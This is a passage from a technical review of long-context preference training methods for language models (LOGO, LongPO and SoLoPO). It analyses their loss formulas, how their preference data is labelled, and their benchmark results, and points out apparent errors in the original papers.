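The threshold is puzzling because no chunk could pass it for any of the four questions printed with the training samples. None of them contains more than six entities, and the one about the grapes contains no names. The program may count ordinary nouns or repeated mentions, or it may just take the highest-scoring chunks. Anyone reimplementing LOGO should check which chunks a threshold selects before relying on it.

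It is also unclear who wrote the preferred responses. According to the method description, the model writes them, but the printed samples label them "ground truth", and the preferred responses are much shorter than the rejected ones. If they came with the source data, another model such as GPT-4 probably wrote them. The two responses in each pair would then differ in who wrote them as well as in what the writer had read, and the policy could lower the loss by copying the style of the preferred responses.

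### An example with four chunks

Suppose a document has four chunks, and the question is "What pressure limit applies to tank T-7 at the Leeds plant?" To keep the example small, we count a chunk as relevant if it shares at least two names with the question.

| Chunk | Content | Shared names | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tank T-7 at the Leeds plant was approved for 70 megapascals. | 2 | Relevant |
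| 2 | Since its repair in 2024, tank T-7 at the Leeds plant has had a limit of 55 megapascals. | 2 | Relevant |
| 3 | The newest tanks at the York plant may hold 90 megapascals. | 0 | Irrelevant |
| 4 | Staff must wear ear protection near the compressors. | 0 | Irrelevant |

The model answers "55 megapascals, since the repair in 2024" when it reads chunks 1 and 2, "90 megapascals" when it reads chunks 3 and 4, and "70 megapascals" when it reads chunks 1 and 4. The last two answers are the rejected responses, and both are wrong given the training context, which contains chunks 1, 2 and 3. The answer of 70 is more useful because a reader who missed the later change would give it. The policy has to use chunk 2 to tell it from the correct answer.

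If the mixture had contained chunks 2 and 4 instead, the model would probably have answered "55 megapascals", and a correct answer would have become the rejected response. This is likely whenever one chunk is enough to answer the question, because mixtures always contain some relevant text. A mixture can also be almost identical to the training context. The rejected response is then the model's normal answer, which becomes more likely to be right as models improve.

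The opposite error occurs when the scoring misses evidence. Suppose chunk 1 adds that the tank was repaired in 2024, and chunk 2 instead reads "After a repair, no tank may exceed 55 megapascals." The answer now requires both chunks, but the scoring may miss chunk 2 because it contains no name from the question. The preferred response, written from chunk 1 alone, is "70 megapascals". A rejected response written from chunks 2 and 4 could be "55 megapascals", which is correct. If the training context includes chunk 2, the pair trains the policy to ignore it.

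Paraphrases cause the same problem, for example when a passage calls T-7 "the largest vessel at the northern site". LOGO's labels are therefore least reliable on questions with scattered evidence, which are an important reason to train on long documents. Tang and colleagues do not report how many rejected responses were correct. Where the source data contains a reference answer, a developer could drop the rejected responses that agree with it.

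### The loss and its likelihood term

LOGO's loss extends SimPO to $M$ rejected responses. With the reward $s(y)$ defined earlier, which is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LOGO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log\sigma\Bigl(s(y_w)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s\bigl(y_l^{(j)}\bigr)-\gamma\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

When $M=1$, the formula reduces to the loss of Meng and colleagues. The originally published version of the formula above divides every rejected response's log-probability by the same length $|y_l|$. The version here uses each response's own length, which was presumably the intent.

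Tang and colleagues could not identify the specific error in a response, so they pushed the policy away from several possible errors at once. This helps if the responses are wrong in different ways, but it doesn't make any of them more likely to be wrong. Suppose each rejected response has an independent 20% chance of being correct. With one rejected response per sample, 20% of samples push the policy away from only correct answers. With two, that falls to 4%, but 36% of samples have at least one correct answer among the rejected responses. If all rejected responses are weighted equally, a fifth of the total push is against correct answers either way.

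The mistakes are probably not independent either. If the scoring marks the decisive chunk as irrelevant, that chunk can end up in the context for both rejected responses, and both responses can be correct.

The full loss also has a likelihood term, which Tang and colleagues print with a plus sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LOGO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\bigr].$$

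Training minimises this expression, so the printed term would make the preferred response less probable. The policy could reduce the loss without limit by making all responses less and less probable while keeping the margin constant. The sign should almost certainly be a minus. Tang and colleagues intend the term to preserve what the model learned in supervised fine-tuning, and they found that a larger $\lambda$ made the model better at predicting ordinary text, which is hard to explain with a plus sign.

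They set $\lambda$ to 0.1. For Llama-3 models, they use $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$, far above SimPO's general range, and attribute these values to Meng and colleagues' advice for particular models. With these settings, the likelihood term's strength depends on whether the software sums or averages it over tokens. If it sums, as in the formula, the term pushes the preferred response's probability up at least as hard as the preference loss does once the response reaches 100 tokens. If it averages, the preference loss can push as much as 100 times as hard as the likelihood term.

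### Synthetic position indices

A sample with one preferred and two rejected responses contains the context three times. At 65,536 tokens per context, that is about 197,000 tokens, too many for Tang and colleagues' hardware. They therefore train on 8,192 real tokens and number them as if they came from a longer text.

Language models of this kind use position numbers to work out how far apart two tokens are, and they often handle distances poorly if those distances were absent from training. LOGO trains the model on long distances by skipping position numbers between chunks. For example, the first chunk might get the numbers 2,000 to 2,511 and the second 5,100 to 5,611. Stretching 8,192 tokens across 65,536 positions leaves 57,344 numbers to skip, or 3,584 for each of the 16 chunks. A sample still contains only about 25,000 real tokens.

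In 90% of the data, the position numbers within a chunk are consecutive, which preserves the structure of the text. In the other 10%, the gaps also fall inside chunks, so training covers more of the possible positions. The printed formula for the shifts is meant to use the chunk's place in the sequence, but it uses the remainder after dividing the token's position by the chunk length, which is the token's place inside the chunk. It also draws the shifts at random, with no rule to keep later chunks after earlier ones.

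The larger limitation is that LOGO increases the distance between passages without adding text between them. One relevant chunk makes up 6% of its training context but only about 0.6% of an 80,000-token document. The policy therefore practices connecting distant passages, but gets little practice ignoring the tens of thousands of tokens that would separate them in a real document. Prefix sharing now makes training on real long text more feasible by processing the document once for all responses.

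### Results on LongBench

Tang and colleagues took 4,000 examples from the long-document data used to train one of their base models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct-80K. They took another 2,000 from RedPajama, an open collection of general text, and used the open model Qwen2-70B-Instruct to write questions for them. With $M=2$, these 6,000 examples became 12,000 samples, so each example was apparently used twice. The samples total about 0.3 billion tokens, counting each context three times, once per response. Training took 16 hours on eight 80 GB GPUs.

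The researchers tested mainly on LongBench, a collection of tasks whose texts are mostly shorter than 32,000 tokens, and left out its coding tasks. They report that LOGO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct-80K's average score from 42.3 to 47.0. Ordinary instruction tuning gave 41.8 with the loss computed on the whole text and 42.8 with the loss computed on the answers alone.

The baseline of 42.3 seems to be a mistake, because the five category scores printed next to it average 43.1. If 43.1 is correct, LOGO raises the score by 3.9 points instead of 4.7, and instruction tuning on the answers alone slightly lowers it instead of slightly raising it.

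Other papers report much higher scores for the same base model. In *Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight* (2024), its developers, Zhang, Shao and colleagues, report results that average 46.6 over the five categories. *Flora* (2025), which presents another way of building long training contexts, reports 46.3.

| LongBench category | Base model, Tang and colleagues | After LOGO, Tang and colleagues | Base model, Zhang and colleagues | Base model, *Flora* |
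|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 43.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Questions about several documents | 39.8 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| Summarisation | 22.2 | 28.1 | 28.9 | 15.4 |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 64.3 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 40.9 |
| Synthetic tasks | 46.3 | 53.0 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
| Average | 43.1 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 46.3 |

The last two averages are close, but their category scores differ so much that the studies cannot have tested the model in the same way. Tang and colleagues warn that LongBench results depend heavily on the prompts each team chooses. The comparison within their own experiment is still the fairest, but it doesn't show what the model learned from LOGO. If their prompts suited the base model badly, part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. LOGO's score is only 0.4 points above the one the developers reported for the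 model without LOGO training, and it is lower in three of the five categories.

The distribution of the gain across tasks supports the same conclusion. Scores on questions about documents rose by only 1.0 and 1.4 points, although one would expect avoiding unsupported answers to help most there. Summarisation scores rose by 5.9 points, but automatic scoring of summaries is sensitive to wording and length. On another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that the original Llama-3-8B, reading only 8,000 tokens, outscored GPT-4 at summarising books, and they suspected that the metric was at fault.

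Other base models gained more. Mistral-7B rose from 31.1 to 40.1, and a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token context rose from 29.0 to 36.1. Both improved by at least four points on questions about several documents and by more than six on questions about one. These gains are better evidence that LOGO is useful, at least for weaker models. The original Llama-3-8B, whose context LOGO extended from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, rose from 40.7 to 43.9, but synthetic positions may account for some of that gain. Tang and colleagues also report that LOGO preserved performance on short tasks such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

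In the abstract of the published version, Tang and colleagues describe the 8-billion-parameter model as comparable to GPT-4 on real long-document tasks. Their main results table doesn't include GPT-4, but it does include the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 42.0.

### Why the instruction-tuning baseline is weak

The instruction-tuning runs used LongAlpaca, a set of 12,000 long question-and-answer examples, rather than the LOGO data. Zhang and colleagues had already included LongAlpaca when they trained the base model, so a second round gave it little new material. The model may also have seen parts of LOGO's samples before, since 4,000 of the source examples came from the same developers' data, but the responses and the training contexts were new.

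The table may also contain a copying error. In three of the five categories, the answer-only run has exactly the same scores (39.3, 36.2 and 63.5) as the original 8,000-token Llama-3 in another part of the table. This could be a coincidence, but three exact matches are unlikely for two different models.

A better baseline would fine-tune the same base model on LOGO's preferred responses, with the same contexts and synthetic positions but without the rejected responses. Any remaining advantage for LOGO would come from the rejected responses. Without this run, the experiment cannot separate their effect from the effect of using different data.

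### What changed in the ablations

When Tang and colleagues increased the number of rejected responses, $M$, from one to two to three on Llama-3-8B-Instruct-80K, the LongBench score and the reward margin rose, but the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. They attribute the improvement to the wider range of errors that more responses cover.

That may be right, but each additional response also adds training text and evens out random differences between responses. The growing margin doesn't prove that the answers are better, for the reasons given in over-optimisation studies. A cleaner test would use the same rejected responses in two runs, grouping them under a shared preferred response in one and splitting them into ordinary pairs in the other. If the grouped version did no better, the benefit would come from having more responses, and ordinary SimPO would be enough.

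Raising the likelihood weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by almost 3.5 points, but changed the LongBench score by only about 1.5 points. The likelihood term therefore affected general language ability more than performance on the tasks LOGO is meant to improve.

In the third test, the researchers stretched 4,000 real tokens to 64,000 positions instead of 8,000. Results were worse on both measures, though LOGO still beat instruction tuning. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to position numbers that training rarely or never used. The shorter contexts also contained half as many chunks, which could explain the drop too, because the model had less irrelevant text to ignore and possibly less evidence. Under either explanation, it would be better to use as much real text as memory allows.

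### Equal weights or more weight on the hardest response

LOGO gives every rejected response the same weight, and Tang and colleagues leave other weightings to future work. Equal weighting can hide the most important error. Suppose that, in the four-chunk example, the average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the correct answer, −0.6 for "70 megapascals" and −3.0 for "90 megapascals". The model still scores "70 megapascals" above the correct answer. But the two rejected responses average −1.8, so with $\beta=10$ the margin is 10, well above the target of 3. The sample's weight in training is $\sigma(-7)$, or about 0.001, so the policy learns almost nothing from it. A SimPO pair with "70 megapascals" as its only rejected response would have a weight of 0.993.

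Research on recommendation systems had already produced a loss without this problem. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, train a language model to predict which item a user will choose next, with several other items as rejected responses. For one sample, their loss is

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\,r(y_l^{(j)})-r(y_w)}\Bigr),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{\,r(y_l^{(j)})}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}e^{\,r(y_l^{(k)})}},$$

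where $r$ is the DPO reward and $w_j$ is the share of the downward push that goes to rejected response $j$. With one rejected response, this is the DPO loss. With several, training pushes hardest on the one with the highest reward. If we put the SimPO rewards from the tank example into these weights, practically the entire push falls on "70 megapascals". *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) builds on the same kind of loss for models that read images and text.

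Some evidence suggests that harder rejected responses, meaning those the model is more likely to choose, lead to better models. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports this for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. In chat, sampling less randomly also produced harder rejected responses and a better model, until the responses became too similar. *Mult-DPO* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose test results improved when it drew new rejected items from the current policy at the start of each epoch, favouring those the policy ranked highly.

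If harder responses are more useful, a developer may not need several of them. *Hard Negative Sampling via Large Language Models for Recommendation* (2025) describes generating several rejected items and keeping only the one or few that the current model scores highest, partly to avoid accumulating noise. For questions with known answers, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses a DPO baseline that samples 16 answers from the model and uses the most frequent wrong one as the rejected response. Long-document methods such as LongPO and the one proposed in *SoLoPO* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) have also worked with single pairs.

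These approaches are risky with LOGO's data because nobody has checked the rejected responses. If one of them is correct, a capable model will often give it the highest probability, and a loss that concentrates on the hardest response will suppress the right answer. Equal weights limit that damage but slow learning from plausible errors, so they are a reasonable choice for unchecked responses. A developer who can verify that the rejected responses are wrong would probably do better to train against the most plausible one, or to use weights like those of Chen and colleagues.

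## Pairing an answer from an extract with an answer from the full document

LOGO starts from a question and searches the document for relevant passages, so its labels can be wrong when the search misses one. LongPO instead picks a passage first and has the model write a question about it, so the passage should contain the answer.

### From a chunk to a preference pair

For the first round of training, Chen and colleagues used books, scientific papers and code of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. They processed each document as follows:

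1. Split the document into chunks of up to 32,000 tokens and pick at most four of them at random.
2. Show the model one chunk, have it write four questions, and pick one of them at random.
3. Have the model answer that question from the chunk, which gives the preferred response.
4. Have the same model answer it from the whole document, which gives the rejected response.
5. Discard repetitive or censored responses.

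This produced 45,000 samples for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and 32,000 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without help from people or stronger models. The trained Mistral model then wrote the data for two more rounds, with documents of up to 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

A chunk of 32,000 tokens is much longer than the few paragraphs that usually answer a question. Its main advantage is that it fits within the length Mistral was built for.

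### A target margin for each pair

Let $x_S$ be the question with the chunk and $x_L$ the question with the whole document. LongPO uses the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m')$, with a different margin:

$$m'=\beta\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_L)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_S)\bigr]-\beta\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_L)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_S)\bigr].$$

The policy reads the whole document, while the reference model reads only the chunk. Chen and colleagues describe this as a constraint that keeps the policy's behaviour on long inputs close to the starting model's on short ones.

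Some algebra shows what the change does to a single pair. If $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin, with the reference model reading the whole document, then $m'=m-\delta$, where

$$\delta=\beta\bigl[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_S)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_L)\bigr]+\beta\bigl[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_L)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_S)\bigr].$$

The policy does not appear in $\delta$, so $\delta$ is a fixed number for each pair. LongPO is therefore DPO with a target margin. SimPO's $\gamma$ is also a target margin, but it is the same for every pair.

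Each bracket measures how much more probable a response is under the input that produced it than under the other input. If the responses were random samples, each bracket would average to a KL divergence, which can't be negative. LongPO picks the most probable token at each step instead of sampling, so this holds only approximately, but the target should still be positive for most pairs. The target is large when reading the whole document greatly changes the model's answer, and close to zero when the model handles the document well.

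In the storage-tank pair, the reference model gives the right answer a log-probability of −60 and the wrong one −40 when it reads the whole document. If these become −30 and −55 when it reads only the relevant chunk, the target with $\beta=0.1$ is $0.1\times(30+15)=4.5$. The table shows the effect of the update from the first example, which moved the policy's log-probabilities to −58 and −46.

| Quantity | DPO | LongPO |
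|---|---|---|
| Margin before the update | 0 | −4.5 |
| Weight on the pair before the update | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Margin after the update | 0.8 | −3.7 |
| Weight on the pair after the update | 0.31 | 0.98 |

DPO has already begun to give the pair less weight, although the wrong answer is still more probable. LongPO still gives it nearly full weight. That weight falls to one half only when the policy, given the whole document, favours the right answer by as much as the reference model did given the chunk.

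For a given pair, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only in size. LongPO's loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses, so the target does not stop both from losing probability. If the label is wrong, LongPO pushes the model just as persistently towards the worse answer.

Chen and colleagues combine the questions about one document into a single training sample. Their printed formula adds the probabilities of the responses before taking the logarithm, so the most probable response, usually the shortest, would dominate the sample. Adding the logarithms instead would avoid this. The argument about the target holds either way, because the reference model still contributes only a constant.

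### The reference model on long inputs

Chen and colleagues limit the reference model to the chunk because a model built for short inputs is a poor baseline on long ones. In *LongVPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same case for models that answer questions about videos. They placed a short clip inside a much longer sequence of blank frames. The model's accuracy dropped, most of all when the clip was near the middle, even though the blank frames added no information.

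One method for long videos uses almost the same loss as LongPO. It joins several short clips into one long video and writes a question about one of them, the anchor. The preferred response comes from the anchor and the rejected response from the other clips. The policy sees the whole video, but the reference model scores both responses from the anchor alone. In the paper's comparison, giving the reference model the full video led to worse results on both long-video and general tests. Giving it only the anchor also reduced training time by about 30%.

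In a second stage, Huang and colleagues train on real long videos and give the reference model the full input. This reference model is the one they trained in the first stage, which has learned to find the relevant clip. A developer could do the same with documents by training first on constructed inputs, then using the resulting model as the reference model for training on real documents.

### LongPO's results

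Chen and colleagues compared LongPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses and with DPO on the same pairs. InfiniteBench tests models on answering questions about and summarizing texts of more than 100,000 tokens. RULER contains synthetic tasks of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, such as finding planted facts.

| Mistral-7B | InfiniteBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.82 | 66.4 |
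| SFT | 30.03 | 73.15 |
| DPO | 25.56 | 65.62 |
| LongPO, first round | 39.27 | 86.06 |
| LongPO, third round | 41.21 | 86.56 |

The untrained model scored 14.41% on InfiniteBench's multiple-choice questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was evidently not producing usable answers at that length. LongPO raised the score to 67.25%, which accounts for about 70% of the gain in the InfiniteBench average. Scores rose from 4.93 to 23.51 on open questions and from 22.13 to 27.05 on summaries.

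The Qwen results, which the paper breaks down by length, show that LongPO extended the length at which the model could work but did not improve its performance at lengths it could already handle. On RULER's full set of 13 tasks, LongPO raised the score from 24.5 to 75.4 at 128,000 tokens and from 69.0 to 82.7 at 64,000. At 32,000 tokens the score went from 87.7 to 87.0, and at 4,000 it barely changed. This fits the training data, which contained only documents of more than 64,000 tokens.

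LongPO had little effect on performance on short tasks. Mistral's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 59.15 to 59.99, and its scores on three other tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by about 0.2 points or less. Qwen's scores fell by 0.6 points on MMLU and 1.5 points on a set of science questions. Chen and colleagues report that SFT and DPO lowered Mistral's scores by 10 to 20 points on most short tasks.

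### Were the baselines fair?

LongPO and DPO differ by 13.7 points on InfiniteBench and 20.4 on RULER. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the constraint, because both runs used the same pairs. That explanation holds only if the two runs also matched in every other respect, including the likelihood term.

According to the appendix, the DPO run used the same settings as LongPO, but without the constraint. Those settings include the weight that balances the preference loss against the likelihood term, so the DPO run probably included that term too, though the paper doesn't state this directly. Whether it did matters because LongPO performed clearly worse without the term.

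LongPO's likelihood term is also unusual because it averages over every token of the document as well as the preferred response, so it mostly trains the model to predict long text. The preference loss has a weight of only 0.01, but on a 100,000-token sequence it pushes up the probability of each token in the preferred response 50 to 100 times as strongly as the likelihood term does. The likelihood term can therefore do little to protect the preferred response from likelihood displacement. When Chen and colleagues removed the term, the model probably got worse mainly because it was trained less on long text.

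The SFT run used a learning rate 40 times that of LongPO ($2\times10^{-5}$ against $5\times10^{-7}$). This difference alone could explain much of the drop in its short-task scores. In another ablation, adding the constraint to SFT preserved those scores. SFT has no reference model, so the constraint was presumably a separate penalty, which restricts the policy more directly than a target margin does.

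DPO's drop in performance on short tasks is harder to explain. LongPO's update on each pair has the same direction as DPO's and, if the target is positive, is at least as large, so one would expect it to disturb the model at least as much. LongPO does give more weight than DPO to pairs where the long input changed the answer most, but it isn't obvious why this would prevent a drop of 10 to 20 points.

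A later experiment did not reproduce the loss in short-task performance. Sun and colleagues, who developed SoLoPO, trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary DPO on pairs with inputs of about 7,500 tokens. The model's average on five short-task benchmarks went from 48.6 to 49.0. The model they trained with LongPO averaged 48.1. Their inputs were much shorter than Chen and colleagues', so DPO may still lower short-task scores at 128,000 tokens. But a reference model that reads the long input does not always cause a loss.

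### When the preferred response is not better

Sun and colleagues object that LongPO assigns its labels without checking that the preferred response is better. A model can misread a chunk, or it can answer correctly from both the chunk and the full document. LongPO would then train the model to make a correct answer less likely.

The prompt that Chen and colleagues used to generate questions also makes LongPO likely to reject some better answers. It calls for questions about ideas "across the entire document" and encourages the reader to connect different sections, but the model sees only a chunk when it writes them. Suppose the chunk is a chapter on storage tanks and the model writes the question "What are the document's main safety requirements?" The answer from the chunk lists rules for tanks, while the answer from the whole regulation also covers fire exits and protective clothing. The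 second answer is better during training because the prompt then contains the whole regulation, but LongPO treats it as the rejected response.

The answer to even a specific question can depend on text outside the chunk. If the chunk gives a pressure limit and an annex lowers it, the preferred response is out of date and the rejected one may be right. Writing the question from the chunk guarantees at most that the chunk contains an answer, not that the rest of the document leaves that answer unchanged.

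Huang and colleagues tested a related problem in video. They normally discard clips that look too similar to the anchor, because such a clip might also answer the question. When they deliberately added a similar clip, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.8% on one long-video benchmark and by about two points on two others. A developer using LongPO could filter in a similar way by searching the rest of the document for passages that resemble the chunk, or by asking a model whether the question makes sense without it.

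### SoLoPO's loss

Sun and colleagues change both the data and the loss. They check every pair against a known answer, and they train on the preference using only the short input. A second term then carries the result over to the long input. With $r(x,y)$ as the reward that the chosen method assigns, the loss they use in practice is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SoLo}}=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(r(x_S,y_w)-r(x_S,y_l)-\gamma\bigr)\bigr]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl|r(x_S,y_w)-r(x_L,y_w)\bigr|.$$

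The first term is ordinary preference training on the extract. The second, called reward alignment, penalises any difference between the preferred response's rewards on the extract and the full document. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty. The idea is that adding irrelevant text to the input should not change how good an answer is.

In the DPO version, Sun and colleagues leave the reference model out of the second term and compare only $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_S)$ with $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_L)$, because the reference model's probabilities are constants and have no gradient. But dropping a constant from inside an absolute value changes where the term reaches zero. If the reference model were included, the term would be zero before training, however badly the model handled long inputs, and would then preserve the original gap between the two inputs. The simplified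 term instead requires the policy to close that gap, which removes the weakness that LongPO was designed to avoid.

### The bound behind it

Sun and colleagues justify the split with a theorem that bounds the preference loss on the long input. For a single pair and $\gamma=0$, the argument is short. Let $m_S$ and $m_L$ be the reward margins on the short and long inputs, and let

$$g_w=r(x_L,y_w)-r(x_S,y_w),\qquad g_l=r(x_S,y_l)-r(x_L,y_l).$$

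Then $m_L=g_w+m_S+g_l$. The function $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ is convex, so its value at an average of three numbers is at most the average of its values at those numbers. It also never exceeds $|z|+\log 2$. Together these give

$$\ell(m_L)\le\tfrac13\bigl[\ell(3g_w)+\ell(3m_S)+\ell(3g_l)\bigr]\le\tfrac13\,\ell(3m_S)+|g_w|+|g_l|+\tfrac23\log 2.$$

A low loss on the extract and similar rewards on both inputs therefore limit the loss on the whole document.

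The published theorem also assumes that the better response is no easier to recognise from the long input than from the short one:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x_L)\le p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x_S).$$

The proof applies this assumption to both possible orders of a pair. The probabilities of the two orders add up to 1 on either input, so if neither can be higher on the long input than on the short one, each must be the same on both. The strict form of the assumption therefore cannot hold for both orders. Training on labelled pairs does not require the strict form, because the inequality for a single pair follows from convexity alone. However, the label must be correct for the whole document.

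Sun and colleagues also tested the assumption by taking pairs sampled from 4,000-token inputs, adding irrelevant text to the inputs, and using a DPO-trained model to estimate the preference. The assumption held for 81% of pairs at 8,000 tokens and for about 95% at 24,000 and above. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 103 pairs, and the model had trained on 1,000-token inputs, so it probably became less certain as the inputs grew. The results are stronger evidence about how such models behave than about which answer is better.

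The bound is also loose. Even if every other term were zero, the constant $\tfrac23\log 2\approx0.46$ would remain, so the bound would guarantee only that the model favours the preferred response with a probability of at least 63%. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for the loss, but the evidence for SoLoPO has to come from the experiments.

### Why only the preferred response is aligned

The bound contains a gap for each response, but the loss above penalises only the gap for the preferred response. Sun and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out the other gap. A rejected response such as "No answer" may not use the document at all, so making its reward consistent teaches the model nothing about finding evidence. The rejected response is also usually less probable on the long input than on the short one, so closing the gap would raise its probability on the long input, when training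 should lower it. Leaving out this gap also means the model has to process the long document only once.

They checked the second point on 100 pairs sampled from 1,000-token inputs. In every case, adding irrelevant text up to 32,000 tokens made the responses less probable or left their probability unchanged.

For SimPO, this measurement also makes the choice consistent with the bound. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability, so $g_l$ is positive or zero when the rejected response is no more probable on the long input. In that case $\ell(3g_l)$ is at most $\log 2$, and the term $|g_l|$ is unnecessary. The measurement is taken before training, so the condition could fail later.

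When Sun and colleagues aligned both responses, the rejected response's probability on long inputs rose temporarily and the reward margins ended up smaller. Scores were lower than when they aligned only the preferred response, but mostly still higher than with ordinary training on long pairs.

### Data with known answers

The questions come from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires facts from several passages. MuSiQue marks those passages, so the researchers could build a short and a long input around the same evidence by adding different amounts of unrelated text. The short inputs average 1,100 tokens and the long ones 7,500.

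For each question, the model wrote 32 answers, with reasoning, from the short input. A program checked whether each answer contained the reference answer. The researchers dropped questions where all 32 were correct or all wrong, then drew one correct and one incorrect answer at random for each remaining question. This left 5,000 training examples. For the comparison runs, they made another 5,000 pairs from answers to the long inputs, using the same questions where possible.

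This solves LongPO's labelling problem for questions with short, known answers, but it doesn't solve the problem with abstaining. In the printed example, the question is when the institution behind a student newspaper opened. The preferred response gives 1960, while the rejected one finds no link between the newspaper and a university and ends with "No answer". The prompt tells the model to use this phrase when the passages are insufficient, but every training input contains the evidence, so "No answer" can appear only as a rejected response.

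### What SoLoPO improved

Sun and colleagues applied their loss to DPO, SimPO and ORPO. ORPO combines a likelihood term with a preference term and uses no reference model. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on the question-answering tasks of LongBench and RULER, and on LongBench v2. "Short" and "long" indicate whether the ordinary preference pairs came from short or long inputs.

| Training | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
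|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 44.0 | 29.3 |
| SFT, long | 45.3 | 59.5 | 30.0 |
| DPO, short | 43.2 | 56.6 | 25.5 |
| DPO, long | 46.9 | 62.2 | 29.7 |
| DPO with SoLoPO | 47.8 | 62.8 | 35.2 |
| SimPO, short | 44.1 | 56.0 | 24.6 |
| SimPO, long | 44.6 | 57.5 | 25.4 |
| SimPO with SoLoPO | 48.4 | 63.9 | 31.0 |
| ORPO, long | 45.3 | 55.1 | 26.6 |
| ORPO with SoLoPO | 49.5 | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| LongPO, on SoLoPO's data | 43.7 | 52.2 | 29.6 |
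| LongPO, public model | 32.9 | 45.9 | 33.3 |

The paper's text reports that SoLoPO improves LongBench scores over the original methods by 0.9 points for DPO, 4.3 for SimPO and 10.9 for ORPO. These figures seem to mix two baselines, since 4.3 and 10.9 are the gains over training on short pairs. In the table, the gains over training on long pairs are 0.9 points for DPO, 3.8 for SimPO and 4.2 for ORPO.

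Even the gain of 4.2 for ORPO is doubtful. The two ordinary ORPO runs have the same LongBench scores as the two SFT runs in every category, which suggests that somebody copied the wrong rows. On RULER, where the ORPO and SFT scores do differ, SoLoPO's advantage over ORPO on long pairs is 10 points.

Selection may also explain part of the smallest gains. For every method, Sun and colleagues picked the checkpoint that scored best on LongBench, and for SoLoPO they also chose $\alpha$ by its LongBench score, so a difference of 0.9 points on that benchmark is weak evidence. Training on short pairs alone accounts for about two thirds of what DPO with SoLoPO gained on LongBench and RULER, so much of the improvement did not require long inputs.

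LongBench v2 is a better test of whether the training carries over, because its questions cover many kinds of task and much longer texts. Models trained on long pairs with ordinary SimPO and ORPO scored 25.4 and 26.6, below the untrained model's 29.3. Every question on the benchmark has four options, so the SimPO model's score was close to what guessing would give, even though the model had gained ten points on the LongBench questions, which resemble the training data. The SoLoPO versions all scored above the untrained model, by 1.7 to 5.9 points. Scores varied by about one point between repeated evaluations, but each method seems to have had only one training run.

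The clearest evidence that the loss itself helps comes from a test of finding facts in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues trained on the pairs made from short inputs in two ways, either placing the responses directly after the long input or using SoLoPO's two terms. SoLoPO scored higher than direct placement with DPO (65.6 against 62.0), SimPO (66.5 against 52.7) and ORPO (66.6 against 64.8). The responses and long inputs were the same, so the difference comes from the loss or from SoLoPO's additional use of the short inputs.

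The advantage was smaller on other models. With ORPO on Llama-3.1-8B, SoLoPO scored 46.3 on LongBench, compared with 46.1 for plain SFT on long inputs. It led by about three points on RULER. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper reports a LongBench gain of 1.8 points over DPO on long pairs. However, SoLoPO's two category scores average 52.5, not the printed 53.4, and using 52.5 would halve the gain.

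The comparison with LongPO is harder to interpret. The public LongPO model did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen on LongBench, where most texts are under 32,000 tokens, but four points better on LongBench v2. This fits the RULER results by length. Sun and colleagues suggest that SoLoPO's lead on LongBench v2 may come from its checked labels. But when they trained LongPO on the same checked pairs, it scored 29.6, below the public model's 33.3. The public model had trained on more and far longer documents, so length may have mattered more than label quality on this benchmark. A direct test would be to train LongPO twice on the same long documents, once with all the pairs and once with only those whose preferred response passes a check.

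### Tasks that need the whole document

SoLoPO also makes training faster, because the policy processes the long document once instead of twice. At 8,000 tokens, it cut an ORPO run from 145 minutes to 84. Prefix sharing should give ordinary training on long pairs much of the same speedup.

Both methods assume that a small part of the document is enough to answer the question. Sun and colleagues give translation as a case where this fails. The extract is then the whole document, so the alignment term is zero and SoLoPO becomes ordinary preference training. They estimate that SoLoPO stops saving computation once the extract exceeds about 71% of the document's length.

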